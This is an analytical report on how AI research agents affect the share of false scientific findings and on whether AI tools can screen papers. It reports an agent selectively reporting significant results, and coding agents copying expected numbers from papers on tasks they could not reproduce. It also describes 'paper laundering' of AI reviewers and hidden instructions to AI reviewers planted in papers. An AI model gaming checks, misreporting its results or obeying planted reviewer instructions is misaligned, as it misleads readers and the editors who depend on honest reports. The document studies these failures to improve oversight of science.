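The argument that automation will raise the share of false findings starts with how little it now takes to run a test. The neuroscience journal *eNeuro* has received data-mining papers that look as though an AI or a paper mill wrote them. In *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, its editor-in-chief, Bernard (2026), warns that generative AI makes fraudulent papers faster and cheaper to produce, and harder to tell from honest but uninspired work. He would not call a paper mill's output science even if the statistics were valid, because nobody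 was curious about the question. Readers who reject that definition can still worry about large numbers of tests of ideas that nobody had a reason to believe.

Experience with programming may also have made people too optimistic about automating science. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that code that takes little effort to write usually leads to progress because every version has to run and pass tests. In much of empirical science, the real test is an experiment or an independent replication, and faster analysis of existing data by an agent provides neither.

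Automation could also lower the share of false findings, because agents can recheck published work at a scale people never managed. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used agents to carry out a multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible specifications instead of one, on ten studies from a leading management journal. The median cost was $56 per paper, and the median working time 3.2 hours. SCORE, the large test of social science findings, needed at least five analysts per study to examine the same kind of robustness.

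*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied the method to finance papers. On average, only about 24% of the specifications for a paper supported its result. That doesn't make the results false, since people can reasonably disagree about which specifications a claim has to hold under. The agents also made mistakes. A first audit, also by agents, found errors that needed fixing in the work on 49 papers. After the last audit, 108 serious problems remained across 69 papers, though only 14 of them could change an estimate. The models had probably seen most of the papers in training, so an agent may sometimes have recalled a result instead of computing it.

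### Changing one thing at a time

The formula for PPV, the share of positive findings that are true, can represent both arguments, and it is easier to use here in terms of odds. If 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, the odds that any one is true are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies those odds by the power divided by the false-positive rate. In the base case, that ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16, so the odds become 16 to 9, a PPV of 64%. A second check multiplies the odds again by the chance that it passes a true finding divided by the chance that it passes a false one.

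The table starts from the base case and changes one thing in each row. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a field that relies on agents.

| Per 1,000 hypotheses | True findings | False findings | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 10% true, 80% power, 5% false-positive rate | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Agents test weaker ideas, of which 1% are true | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Selective reporting raises the false-positive rate to 54% and power to 95% | 95 | 486 | 16% |
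| Other teams try to replicate every positive finding on new data | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| A second check shares the first one's errors and passes half of the false positives | 64 | 23 | 74% |

Testing weaker ideas greatly raises the share of false findings, even if every test is run honestly. An agent that works through all the pairs of variables in a health survey would have this problem unless it had some way of picking the plausible ones.

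The 54% in the selective reporting row is Claude Opus 5.5's rate in the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues. The 95% power is an assumption, made because a search that finds significant results in noise should also find them when an effect is real. With these figures, a positive result multiplies the odds that the finding is true by only 1.8 instead of 16. An agent told to run one specified test should do far better.

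Both kinds of second check pass 80% of the true findings, and authors can report either as confirmation of the result. But a replication on new data passes only 5% of the false findings, while the check with shared errors passes 50%, so passing the latter multiplies the odds that a finding is true by only 1.6. An AI reanalysis of the original data is probably closer to the check with shared errors. If the original sample was unusual, many reasonable specifications will show the same false effect. An AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may also miss the same errors.

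If only 1% of the ideas are true and agents also report selectively, PPV falls below 2%. Replicating every positive finding once on new data would raise it to about 22%, and replicating those that held up a second time would raise it to about 82%. If someone funds it, independent replication can therefore make up for a great deal of bad research.

Replication may not keep up with automated research. Suppose laboratories can replicate 125 findings a year, the number of positives in the base case. If agents then test 10,000 hypotheses of the same quality, there will be 1,250 positives, and the laboratories can check only a tenth of them. Discarding those that fail replication leaves about 784 true and 407 false findings. PPV has fallen from 97% to 66%, even though no individual study got worse. Science also has twelve times as many true findings as before, which is a real gain, but nobody knows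 which of the unreplicated findings are true. A reader who trusts only replicated findings is about as well off as before.

### When authors choose their own checks

Most journals can't replicate a study before publishing it. In economics and similar fields, they ask for robustness checks, which are further analyses of the same question. Five favourable checks are good evidence if the author ran only those five, but close to worthless if they are the best of 200, and the paper can look exactly the same in both cases.

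The statistician Nic Fishman and the economist Gabriel Sekeres (2026) have modelled what journals should do when this kind of searching takes few resources. Sekeres gives a simplified version in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. In it, a hypothesis has some prior chance of being true, and there is a fixed list of reasonable tests, each more likely to come out favourable if the hypothesis is true. The author runs as many tests as resources allow and submits only the favourable ones.

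The table below applies the base-case numbers to a journal that requires five favourable checks. Each check comes out favourable 80% of the time for a true hypothesis and 5% of the time for a false one.

| Checks the author can run | Chance that an accepted hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 10% |

With 200 checks, a false hypothesis will yield at least five favourable ones about 97% of the time. The journal has therefore learned almost nothing, and the chance that the hypothesis is true is back to about 10%, where it started. Requiring five favourable checks used to work because checks took effort, which kept the number of attempts low.

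One remedy is to make the requirement grow with the amount of searching. An author who has to report all 200 checks will have about 160 favourable ones if the hypothesis is true and about 10 if it is false, so the journal can easily tell the two cases apart. Another remedy is for the editor to pick the checks at random from the list, so that the number of analyses the author ran in private no longer matters. One favourable random check raises the chance that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 64%, and two raise it to 97%.

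These numbers are based on the assumption that the checks are independent, which Sekeres calls a failing of the analysis. Checks on the same dataset overlap, so a second favourable check adds less evidence than calculated. No number of checks on the same data will reveal an unlucky sample or a faulty measure.

A random audit also works only if the author had no say in the list of specifications, or at least settled it before seeing results. Even then, an agent can search over hypotheses instead of specifications. If an audit passes only one false hypothesis in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 of them still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

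The blogger dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, summarises estimates from a working paper by Fishman and Sekeres. An agent reproduced a paper's baseline analysis in 14 minutes, about 170 times faster than the fastest human reanalysis in a comparable set, which took 40 hours. With that speedup, journals would need to ask for about 7,000 checks instead of 50 to keep false acceptances at 5%. Fishman and Sekeres use this number to argue that journals should stop counting checks and instead audit a list fixed in advance. Demanding lower p-values works less well in their model, because authors respond by searching longer. The speedup estimate rests on a single timing comparison, and the rest of the calibration on 103 economics papers, so the exact figures will change, but the speedup is so large that the conclusion probably doesn't depend on them.

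The editor can also run an analysis in 14 minutes, so the speed helps both sides, and whoever chooses the tests has the advantage.

### A literature with few null results

AI agents get many of their hypotheses from published papers, which mostly report successes. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that agents will inherit this bias and make it worse.

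Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful, while one project replicated about 36 of 100 studies, so the gap is 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are about 0.60 and 0.35.

An AI system could widen the gap in three steps:

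1. It searches for papers that resemble its hypothesis, and supporting papers tend to resemble it more than null results do.
2. It summarises mixed evidence as a cleaner story than the evidence supports.
3. An automated reviewer prefers confident and novel claims, and decides which ideas go forward.

Chauhan gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is 2.18. These multipliers are the weakest part of the argument. They are rounded guesses based on related research, such as a finding that language models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries of scientific papers. Chauhan acknowledges that nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't fall below 1 even for a system that looks hard for failed studies. Because the index assumes amplification, it can't be used as evidence of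 it.

The gap estimates are rough too. The figure for drug discovery comes largely from an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, of which only six (11%) were reproduced. Chauhan gives the count as 11, apparently mistaking the percentage for the number. The figure for cancer biology comes from a later project on similar research, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.35 may reflect how the two projects chose and judged studies. For comparison, SCORE found that 90% of claims in social science papers were significant and that 55% of the claims it tested replicated, which would put the gap at about 0.35. A failed replication doesn't prove a claim false, so the true gap could be smaller.

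The basic mechanism remains plausible without the numbers. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. Many early studies supported it, but a large preregistered replication in 2016 found little sign of the effect. A system that retrieves mainly the early papers could propose a new treatment based on ego depletion, with real references and no invented facts. In the PPV model, the system draws from a pool with a lower share of true hypotheses than the early papers suggest.

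The bias also affects checking. If two agents reach the same conclusion after reading the same one-sided literature, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a source of error. Chauhan worries in particular about AI systems citing earlier AI papers as independent confirmation. There is no direct evidence yet that this happens on a large scale, but models do overlook corrections. In one study that Chauhan cites, GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, none of which mentioned the problem. Newer models that can search the web may do better.

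Automation could increase or reduce the reporting of null results, depending on how people design the systems. An agent can write up a failed experiment in minutes, which removes one of the main reasons researchers leave them unpublished. But *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that writes papers and whose code requires non-significant analyses, other than the main one, to be left out of the manuscript. The system still logs these analyses and must count them when it corrects for multiple testing. This protects the p-values in the paper and is better than what many human authors do, but anyone who reads only the paper, including another AI agent, won't learn what failed.

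### What it costs to settle a question

The PPV model treats a second check as readily available, but the effort a check takes varies enormously. An RSA number is the product of two large primes. Finding them can take months of computing, but anyone who has them can confirm the answer by multiplying. In contrast, a link between diet and depression in survey data may take years of follow-up to settle, if anyone can settle it at all.

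| Claim | Decisive check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These are the prime factors of an RSA number | Multiply them | Nothing about the product |
| This formal proof is valid | Run a proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| This designed protein binds its target | Test it in a laboratory | Whether it would work as a medicine |
| This drug helps patients | Run a clinical trial, often for years | Rare side effects, and patients unlike those in the trial |
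| This food causes or prevents depression | Follow people for years, or run a trial if one is feasible | Often, whether something else explains the link |

AI safety research has the further difficulty that a decisive test may be dangerous.

The protein row shows that a check in the middle of the range can screen out many unsuccessful designs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that in the main experiment a partner laboratory tested 322 small proteins and found evidence of binding in 35. GPT-6.2 had designed the proteins, with specialist biology tools handling some key steps.

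That is a hit rate of about 11%. If OpenAI had published the 322 designs as findings without testing them, nearly nine in ten would have been wrong. The list is still useful to a laboratory, which can discard the failures and keep the 35. A low PPV before testing does little harm if everyone understands that testing comes next, but it does harm in fields where the untested list gets published, as with the formulaic papers on NHANES, the US health survey.

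### Mathematics in 2026

The volume of AI-generated results in mathematics has already risen sharply. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and puts the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

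The October results in mathematics deserve more trust than findings in nutrition would, because other people can check proofs without collecting any data. About 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. If an AI company had instead released 372 observational studies in nutrition on one day, readers would have had good reason to ignore them, because finding the errors would take years and nobody might try.

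Selective reporting also matters much less here. OpenAI published results on roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems its model had attempted. In an empirical field, testing 4,000 hypotheses and publishing the best 372 would be p-hacking on a huge scale. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other problems the model failed to solve. A proof checker's false-positive rate is close to zero, which in the PPV formula outweighs even a very low prior. If only 1% of attempted proofs were valid, and the checker passed one invalid proof in 10,000, about 99% of the proofs that passed would still be valid.

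Even with a proof checker, people must still judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writing it in Lean mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the theorem would be trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would be no closer to a solution. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the OpenAI release matched the original problems.

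Reading a statement is usually much easier than reading a proof. One of the October papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick. An outside mathematician can compare those nine lines with the intended claim in an afternoon. Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the check.

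The other 58% of the October results lacked a complete certificate, so mathematicians have to read at least part of each argument. Some of the papers also depend on one another. For example, the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, a famous question about equations in fractions, relies on two other results from the same release, and an error in either would undermine it. Formal checking may soon cover more of this work, since AI systems are getting good at translating ordinary proofs into a form a computer can verify. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported in November that this ability is changing the field. But if an AI also writes the formal statement, people will have to check the statement more carefully.

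A certificate also does not explain the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results if and when they understand them, and considers this a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. But a field can do without that understanding if the only concern is how many published results are false.

### Verifiable and open-ended research

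Other sciences won't necessarily follow mathematics just because the same models work in both. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with an automatic test of success and its performance on open-ended ones. Companies can train a model on the first kind by rewarding it whenever it passes the test, but there is no such test for choosing a hypothesis or deciding what evidence would settle it.

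The main evidence Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two machine learning papers and the original authors rejected both. All three helped run that experiment, so it isn't independent support. Two papers at one point in time can show a gap, but not that it is growing. The contrast with the mathematical results of the same year fits their account, though those results came from later, stronger models.

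Kirgis and colleagues also explain why success in peer review would not close the gap. Generating a paper is so cheap that a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted. Fishman and Sekeres describe the same problem with robustness checks.

If the gap persists, automation will have opposite effects in different fields. Where a decisive check is quick and cheap, agents can be wrong most of the time and still add a lot of reliable knowledge. Where checks are slow or expensive, the same agents will produce plausible findings faster than anyone can test them. PPV will then depend on how well the agents choose hypotheses and how honestly they report results, which are the open-ended parts of the work.

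How long a check takes isn't fixed, however. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They would rather ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. Many people instead dismiss AI's promise or assume that a superintelligent system will get around the problem. Such simulations would themselves need testing against real patients. If a simulation shared the errors of the model that designed the drugs, many of that model's bad drugs would pass.

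## Can AI systems catch bad research before people rely on it?

AI may make papers easier to produce, but editors can also use it to check them. Existing tools screen papers for signs of fraud, rerun the analysis, review the methods, or predict whether a finding would replicate. They do best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a cited paper exists, and worst when judging whether a study is good.

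### Screening for signs of fraud

Fraud screens look for traces that fabrication tends to leave, such as reused images, invented references and template wording. Services such as ImageTwin and Proofig now scan millions of figures for duplication, manipulation and AI generation, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025). Copied images are the easiest for these services to catch, because anyone can compare the two copies. A newly generated fake has no original to match, and Li warns in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals* (2026) that such images already get past editors.

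References are easier to check. Nature's news team, working with the screening company Grounded AI, estimated that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 probably contain invalid references generated by AI. Its article also cites an analysis of four computer science conferences in 2025, which found that 2% to 6% of papers had references with reworded titles or references that the analysts could not find. A reference that can't be found isn't always fake, since databases leave out some books and obscure journals, but the paper's author can show that the source exists by sending a copy.

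Template wording is the weakest of these signals, because honest authors also write formulaic papers. Scancar and colleagues' cancer-paper classifier uses only titles and abstracts, which a paper mill could easily have a language model reword. AcademicJobs' *Machine Learning Detects 260,000+ Paper Mill Publications in Cancer Research* reports that the classifier flagged 72% of the problematic papers from earlier studies of misidentified cell lines and gene sequences. Three journals are piloting it, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where one of its developers works, and a person still has to check each flag.

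### How many honest papers a screen flags

The classifier catches 87% of paper-mill papers and passes 96% to 99% of genuine ones. Suppose a journal runs it on 10,000 submissions, of which 1% come from mills. It would flag 87 of the 100 mill papers. If it also flagged 4% of the 9,900 genuine papers, that would add 396 false flags, and only 87 of the 483 flagged papers (18%) would be from mills.

| Share of submissions from mills | Mill papers flagged | Honest papers flagged (if it passes 96%) | Correct flags | Honest papers flagged (if it passes 99%) | Correct flags |
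|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 360 | 71% | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 87 | 396 | 18% | 99 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 400 | 2% | 100 | 8% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the positive predictive value (PPV) of research findings. When paper-mill papers are rare, most flags are false, even though the classifier labels roughly 96% of papers correctly. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would mostly be rejecting papers by honest authors.

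The flags are still useful for deciding where to look. An editor who examined 483 papers at random would find about five from mills, while the 483 flagged papers contain 87. A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes. If an image screen had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 76 mill papers and 16 honest ones would fail both checks. A second text classifier would help much less, because it would probably flag the same honest but formulaic papers.

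### Rerunning the analysis

An agent that reruns a paper's code can find missing data, code that doesn't run, and published numbers that don't match the output. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested this on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and it got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task right for 35.8% of the papers. Much of the difference came from Claude Code independently fixing mundane problems such as missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. In 2024, the best agent scored only 19% on the hardest level of a similar benchmark.

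Real papers are harder to reproduce than those in the benchmark, which included only results that came out the same in three manual runs, apart from ten tasks with missing data or code. SCORE's researchers, by comparison, could not find the data for most of the papers they examined.

The ten impossible tasks tested whether an agent would report that it couldn't reproduce a result. With only the code and data, both agents did so every time. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code was right on 63.3% of these tasks and Codex on 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. The test is small, but it suggests that hiding the published results from the agent is an easy precaution. Having the paper raised Claude Code's overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, so hiding it would reduce that accuracy only slightly.

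Rerunning a study's original code reproduces any mistakes in it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* by giving AI agents the study's data and its description of the methods, but not the code. The agents write their own code, and if their results differ from the published ones, the original code may not do what the study describes. A mismatch can also mean that the description was vague or that the agent made a mistake, so someone has to trace the cause.

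The best evidence on finding coding errors comes from *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper, look for errors and propose robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article or code themselves.

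| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% is clearly out of date. More worryingly, researchers with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as researchers without it (p = 0.006). Those with ChatGPT may have trusted it too much or spent their time writing prompts instead of reading the code. A repeat with current agents could give quite different results, but the trial shows that adding AI to a human check can make the check worse.

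### Reviewing the methods

Code can run without errors even when the study is badly designed. To test how much an auditor needs to see, Luo and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit research projects produced by two AI scientist systems. For each of the four failures they had studied, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the failure. The model saw either the final paper alone or the paper with the code and the trace logs, which record what the AI scientist did at each step.

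| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selecting results after seeing test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone was nearly useless. A better model would probably not do much better with the same information, because researchers can leave experiments out of a paper without saying so. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, human reviewers also saw only a summary, and they passed most of the belief-driven analyses.

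With logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. A newer model may well do better. However, Luo and colleagues inserted examples of data leakage and metric misuse by hand because both were rare in the original projects, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The method also depends on complete logs, since it would miss any analyses an agent tried in an unlogged session.

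Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. The case for this is strong even if the auditor's accuracy never improves, because a human investigator needs the same records.

### How authors can fool AI reviewers

AI reviewers can find real problems. At the AI conference AAAI 2026, which provided AI reviews alongside human ones, survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that tools built to find errors in papers have false-positive rates as high as 35%.

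The scores that AI reviewers give are much less reliable than their comments. Science News covered the problem in July 2026 in Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. The study by Baumann and colleagues shows how little effort it takes:

1. They picked 60 random submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference and had AI models review them.
2. They gave each paper and its AI review to a language model, which rewrote the text without running any new experiments.
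3. They sent the rewritten paper back to the AI reviewers.

Rewriting raised the average score by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Most changes were stylistic, with more hedging words such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust". Some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so a paper could become less accurate and still score higher.

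Half a point could easily matter for a paper near the threshold, though it won't rescue a terrible one. Some researchers have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid. Baumann and colleagues call their method "paper laundering" and point out that it breaks no current rule, because conferences allow authors to use AI to improve their writing.

Even without laundering, AI scores correlated only weakly with human experts' scores (0.15), and more strongly with each other (0.49). GPT reviewers gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude reviewers 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3.

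Baumann and colleagues also studied 8,015 ICLR papers that had received at least one human review and at least one review that a detector classified as AI-generated. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average human score ranks the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score does so about 71% of the time. This gap probably overstates the human advantage, because many of these papers had more human than AI reviews, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

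### Why a checker may share the author's errors

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a reviewer that makes different mistakes from the author. Suppose a language model has learned from thousands of careless examples that it is fine to tune a method on the test set. It will do this without comment in its own research, and it won't flag the problem when it reviews a paper that describes doing the same. Repeating the review with the same model, or with five more copies of it, won't help.

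Baumann and colleagues make the same argument about peer review in general. Human reviewers have many biases, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews. Models trained on similar data tend to have the same biases. AI reviews also look alike. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrase in ICLR's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

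If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers. At r = 0.49, five AI reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only about two. This is a worst case, since AI reviewers may agree partly by correctly recognising which papers are better.

Models may also favour text that resembles their own. In the laundering experiment, GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. That fits self-preference, but Claude may raise its scores less whichever model does the rewriting, and nobody tested a Claude rewriter to check. Claude's scores also rose, so choosing a reviewer from another company reduces the problem without removing it.

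Checks that run something are less vulnerable. For example, software can search a database for a reference or run a script to see if it produces the published number, and neither result depends on a model's judgement of good research. An agent can still misreport the result, as Claude Code did with some of the impossible tasks, so ordinary software should record the result where possible.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

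SCORE originally aimed to produce something like a credit score for science. Adam Russell, who conceived the programme at DARPA, hoped policymakers could use such a score to tell robust findings from those fit only for "a book in the airport", as Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times. SCORE therefore tested whether people or machines could predict the results of its replications.

People did fairly well at predicting which claims would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science, a group that discussed each claim in a structured way before judging it was right 76% of the time, and a group that traded on the outcomes in a prediction market was right 78% of the time. About half of the claims replicated, so guessing would be right around 50% of the time. Each figure comes from the measure on which that group did best, so both are slightly high.

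*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three machine systems was consistently effective. The systems tried to predict the experts' assessments and matched their general distribution modestly well, but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

A public competition has since produced better results. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes three rounds in which teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. The organisers graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

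| Round | Claims graded | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the highest- and lowest-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points (78% and 33%) |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points (61% and 29%) |

The models clearly had some predictive ability in the last two rounds. But the results include only each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so a team that entered several models had several chances to beat 0.25 by luck. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, while the third used studies of health behaviour. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had learned patterns specific to SCORE, though 41 claims are too few to be sure.

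Before the final round, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* said that a viable tool would need scores consistently below 0.20. Current models could help a funder decide which studies to replicate first, but they are not good enough for deciding what to publish. In the last two rounds, around three in ten of the lowest-rated claims replicated.

Agents could eventually carry out replications instead of predicting their results. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on both claims that replicated and claims that did not. Earlier benchmarks used only papers whose results reproduced or replicated fully, so an agent that approved everything could have scored well.

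### Integrity checks and quality scores

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that journals should treat integrity filtering very differently from epistemic filtering. An integrity filter checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, with references that exist, text that isn't plagiarised, and code that produces the reported results. Passing doesn't make a paper good, but failing usually means that something is wrong. An epistemic filter scores how good the science is, using signals such as robustness, replicability or preregistration.

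Hullman reviewed 23 recent papers that propose signals of research quality for AI to check. She says such work often shows only that AI can detect a signal, then assumes that the signal identifies good research. She gives several reasons to doubt this:

- A result that holds under 80% of specifications doesn't have an 80% chance of being true, because the specifications aren't a random sample of anything. Somebody chose them, and experts disagree about which belong.
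- False findings can replicate and true ones can fail to. For example, a machine learning method that benefits from leaked test data will beat its rivals every time someone repeats the comparison.
- A journal that demands preregistration will favour questions that are easy to specify in advance over exploratory work, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning.
- Authors will put their effort into whatever the filter measures and neglect things it can't measure, such as better theory.

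The last point applies to integrity checks too, but the incentive does much less harm there. The easiest way to pass a reference check is to cite real papers, whereas an AI reviewer's score may be easiest to raise by disguising the paper's flaws.

Sound papers can fail integrity checks. A study of confidential medical records may use data that nobody else can access, so the analysis can't be rerun, and some machine learning results vary from one run to the next. It therefore makes sense to return a paper that fails only when there is no good explanation. Passing every check is little evidence that a paper is reliable, as the formulaic NHANES papers showed.

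Baumann and colleagues want AI reviewers to resist gaming before anyone deploys them. Hullman thinks no reviewer can meet that standard, because any score that affects publication gives authors something to optimise. She would instead have developers state what an AI reviewer's signal is supposed to measure, which decision it should inform, and how it could mislead. Leaving the decision to a human reviewer isn't enough, in her view, because busy people tend to defer to the flags they see. The trial by Brodeur and colleagues gives some reason for this worry.

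### Too many submissions

Editors can reply that they have to filter papers somehow. The 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026 received 75,800 reviews. Hullman herself accepts that the number of submissions may justify some use of AI. She describes a "review death spiral" in which overworked reviewers become less accurate. This encourages people to submit more weak papers, which adds to the workload.

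Editors are also losing clumsy writing as a rough warning sign of weak work, because almost anyone can now fix it with AI. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" without improving the underlying argument.

Refusing to adopt AI review doesn't keep it out. An AI-text detector classified 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. At ICML 2026, another major conference, organisers flagged about 1% of reviews for breaking a no-AI rule that the reviewers had explicitly accepted. For many papers, the realistic alternative to an official AI review is a rushed human review, or one that a reviewer generated with a chatbot and submitted as their own.

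This is a good argument for using imperfect checks to decide which papers need a closer look. Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate that reproducing a single study by hand costs about $365 at leading economics journals, so an agent that handles the easy cases frees money for the difficult ones. It is a much weaker argument for rejecting papers by AI score. Someone who looks closely at a flagged paper can discover that the flag was wrong, but nobody will if a low score leads to rejection without review. Rejecting papers this way also favors authors who know how to disguise a paper's flaws over those who don't.

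NeurIPS 2026 is testing AI as an aid to human reviewers. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Editors who already rank papers by AI score could run a simpler test by sending a random sample of the lowest-ranked papers for full review, which would show how many good papers they are rejecting because of the score.

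## Which research rules and statistical corrections work on AI agents?

An editor reading a finished paper sees only the analyses that its authors chose to report. Other safeguards either make researchers commit to an analysis before they know the results, or correct the results for how the researchers chose the analysis. Scientists tried several of these safeguards on human research long before AI agents existed, and some worked much better than others.

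### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration does little good if nobody compares the paper with the plan. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study in which only 13% of clinical trials reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. Most dropped registered outcomes and added new ones. In a set of psychology experiments with public plans, about 70% of the published reports left out at least one outcome measure, and the missing outcomes were much more likely to be negative. Still, researchers could count these omissions only because they had the plans to compare with the reports.

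A Registered Report makes the plan harder to ignore. Authors send a journal their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data, as *Practical routes to preregistration* explains. If reviewers think the question is worth asking and the study can answer it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it. According to *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science*, reviewers assess both the plan and the finished paper, so they can spot deviations that readers of an ordinary preregistered study might miss.

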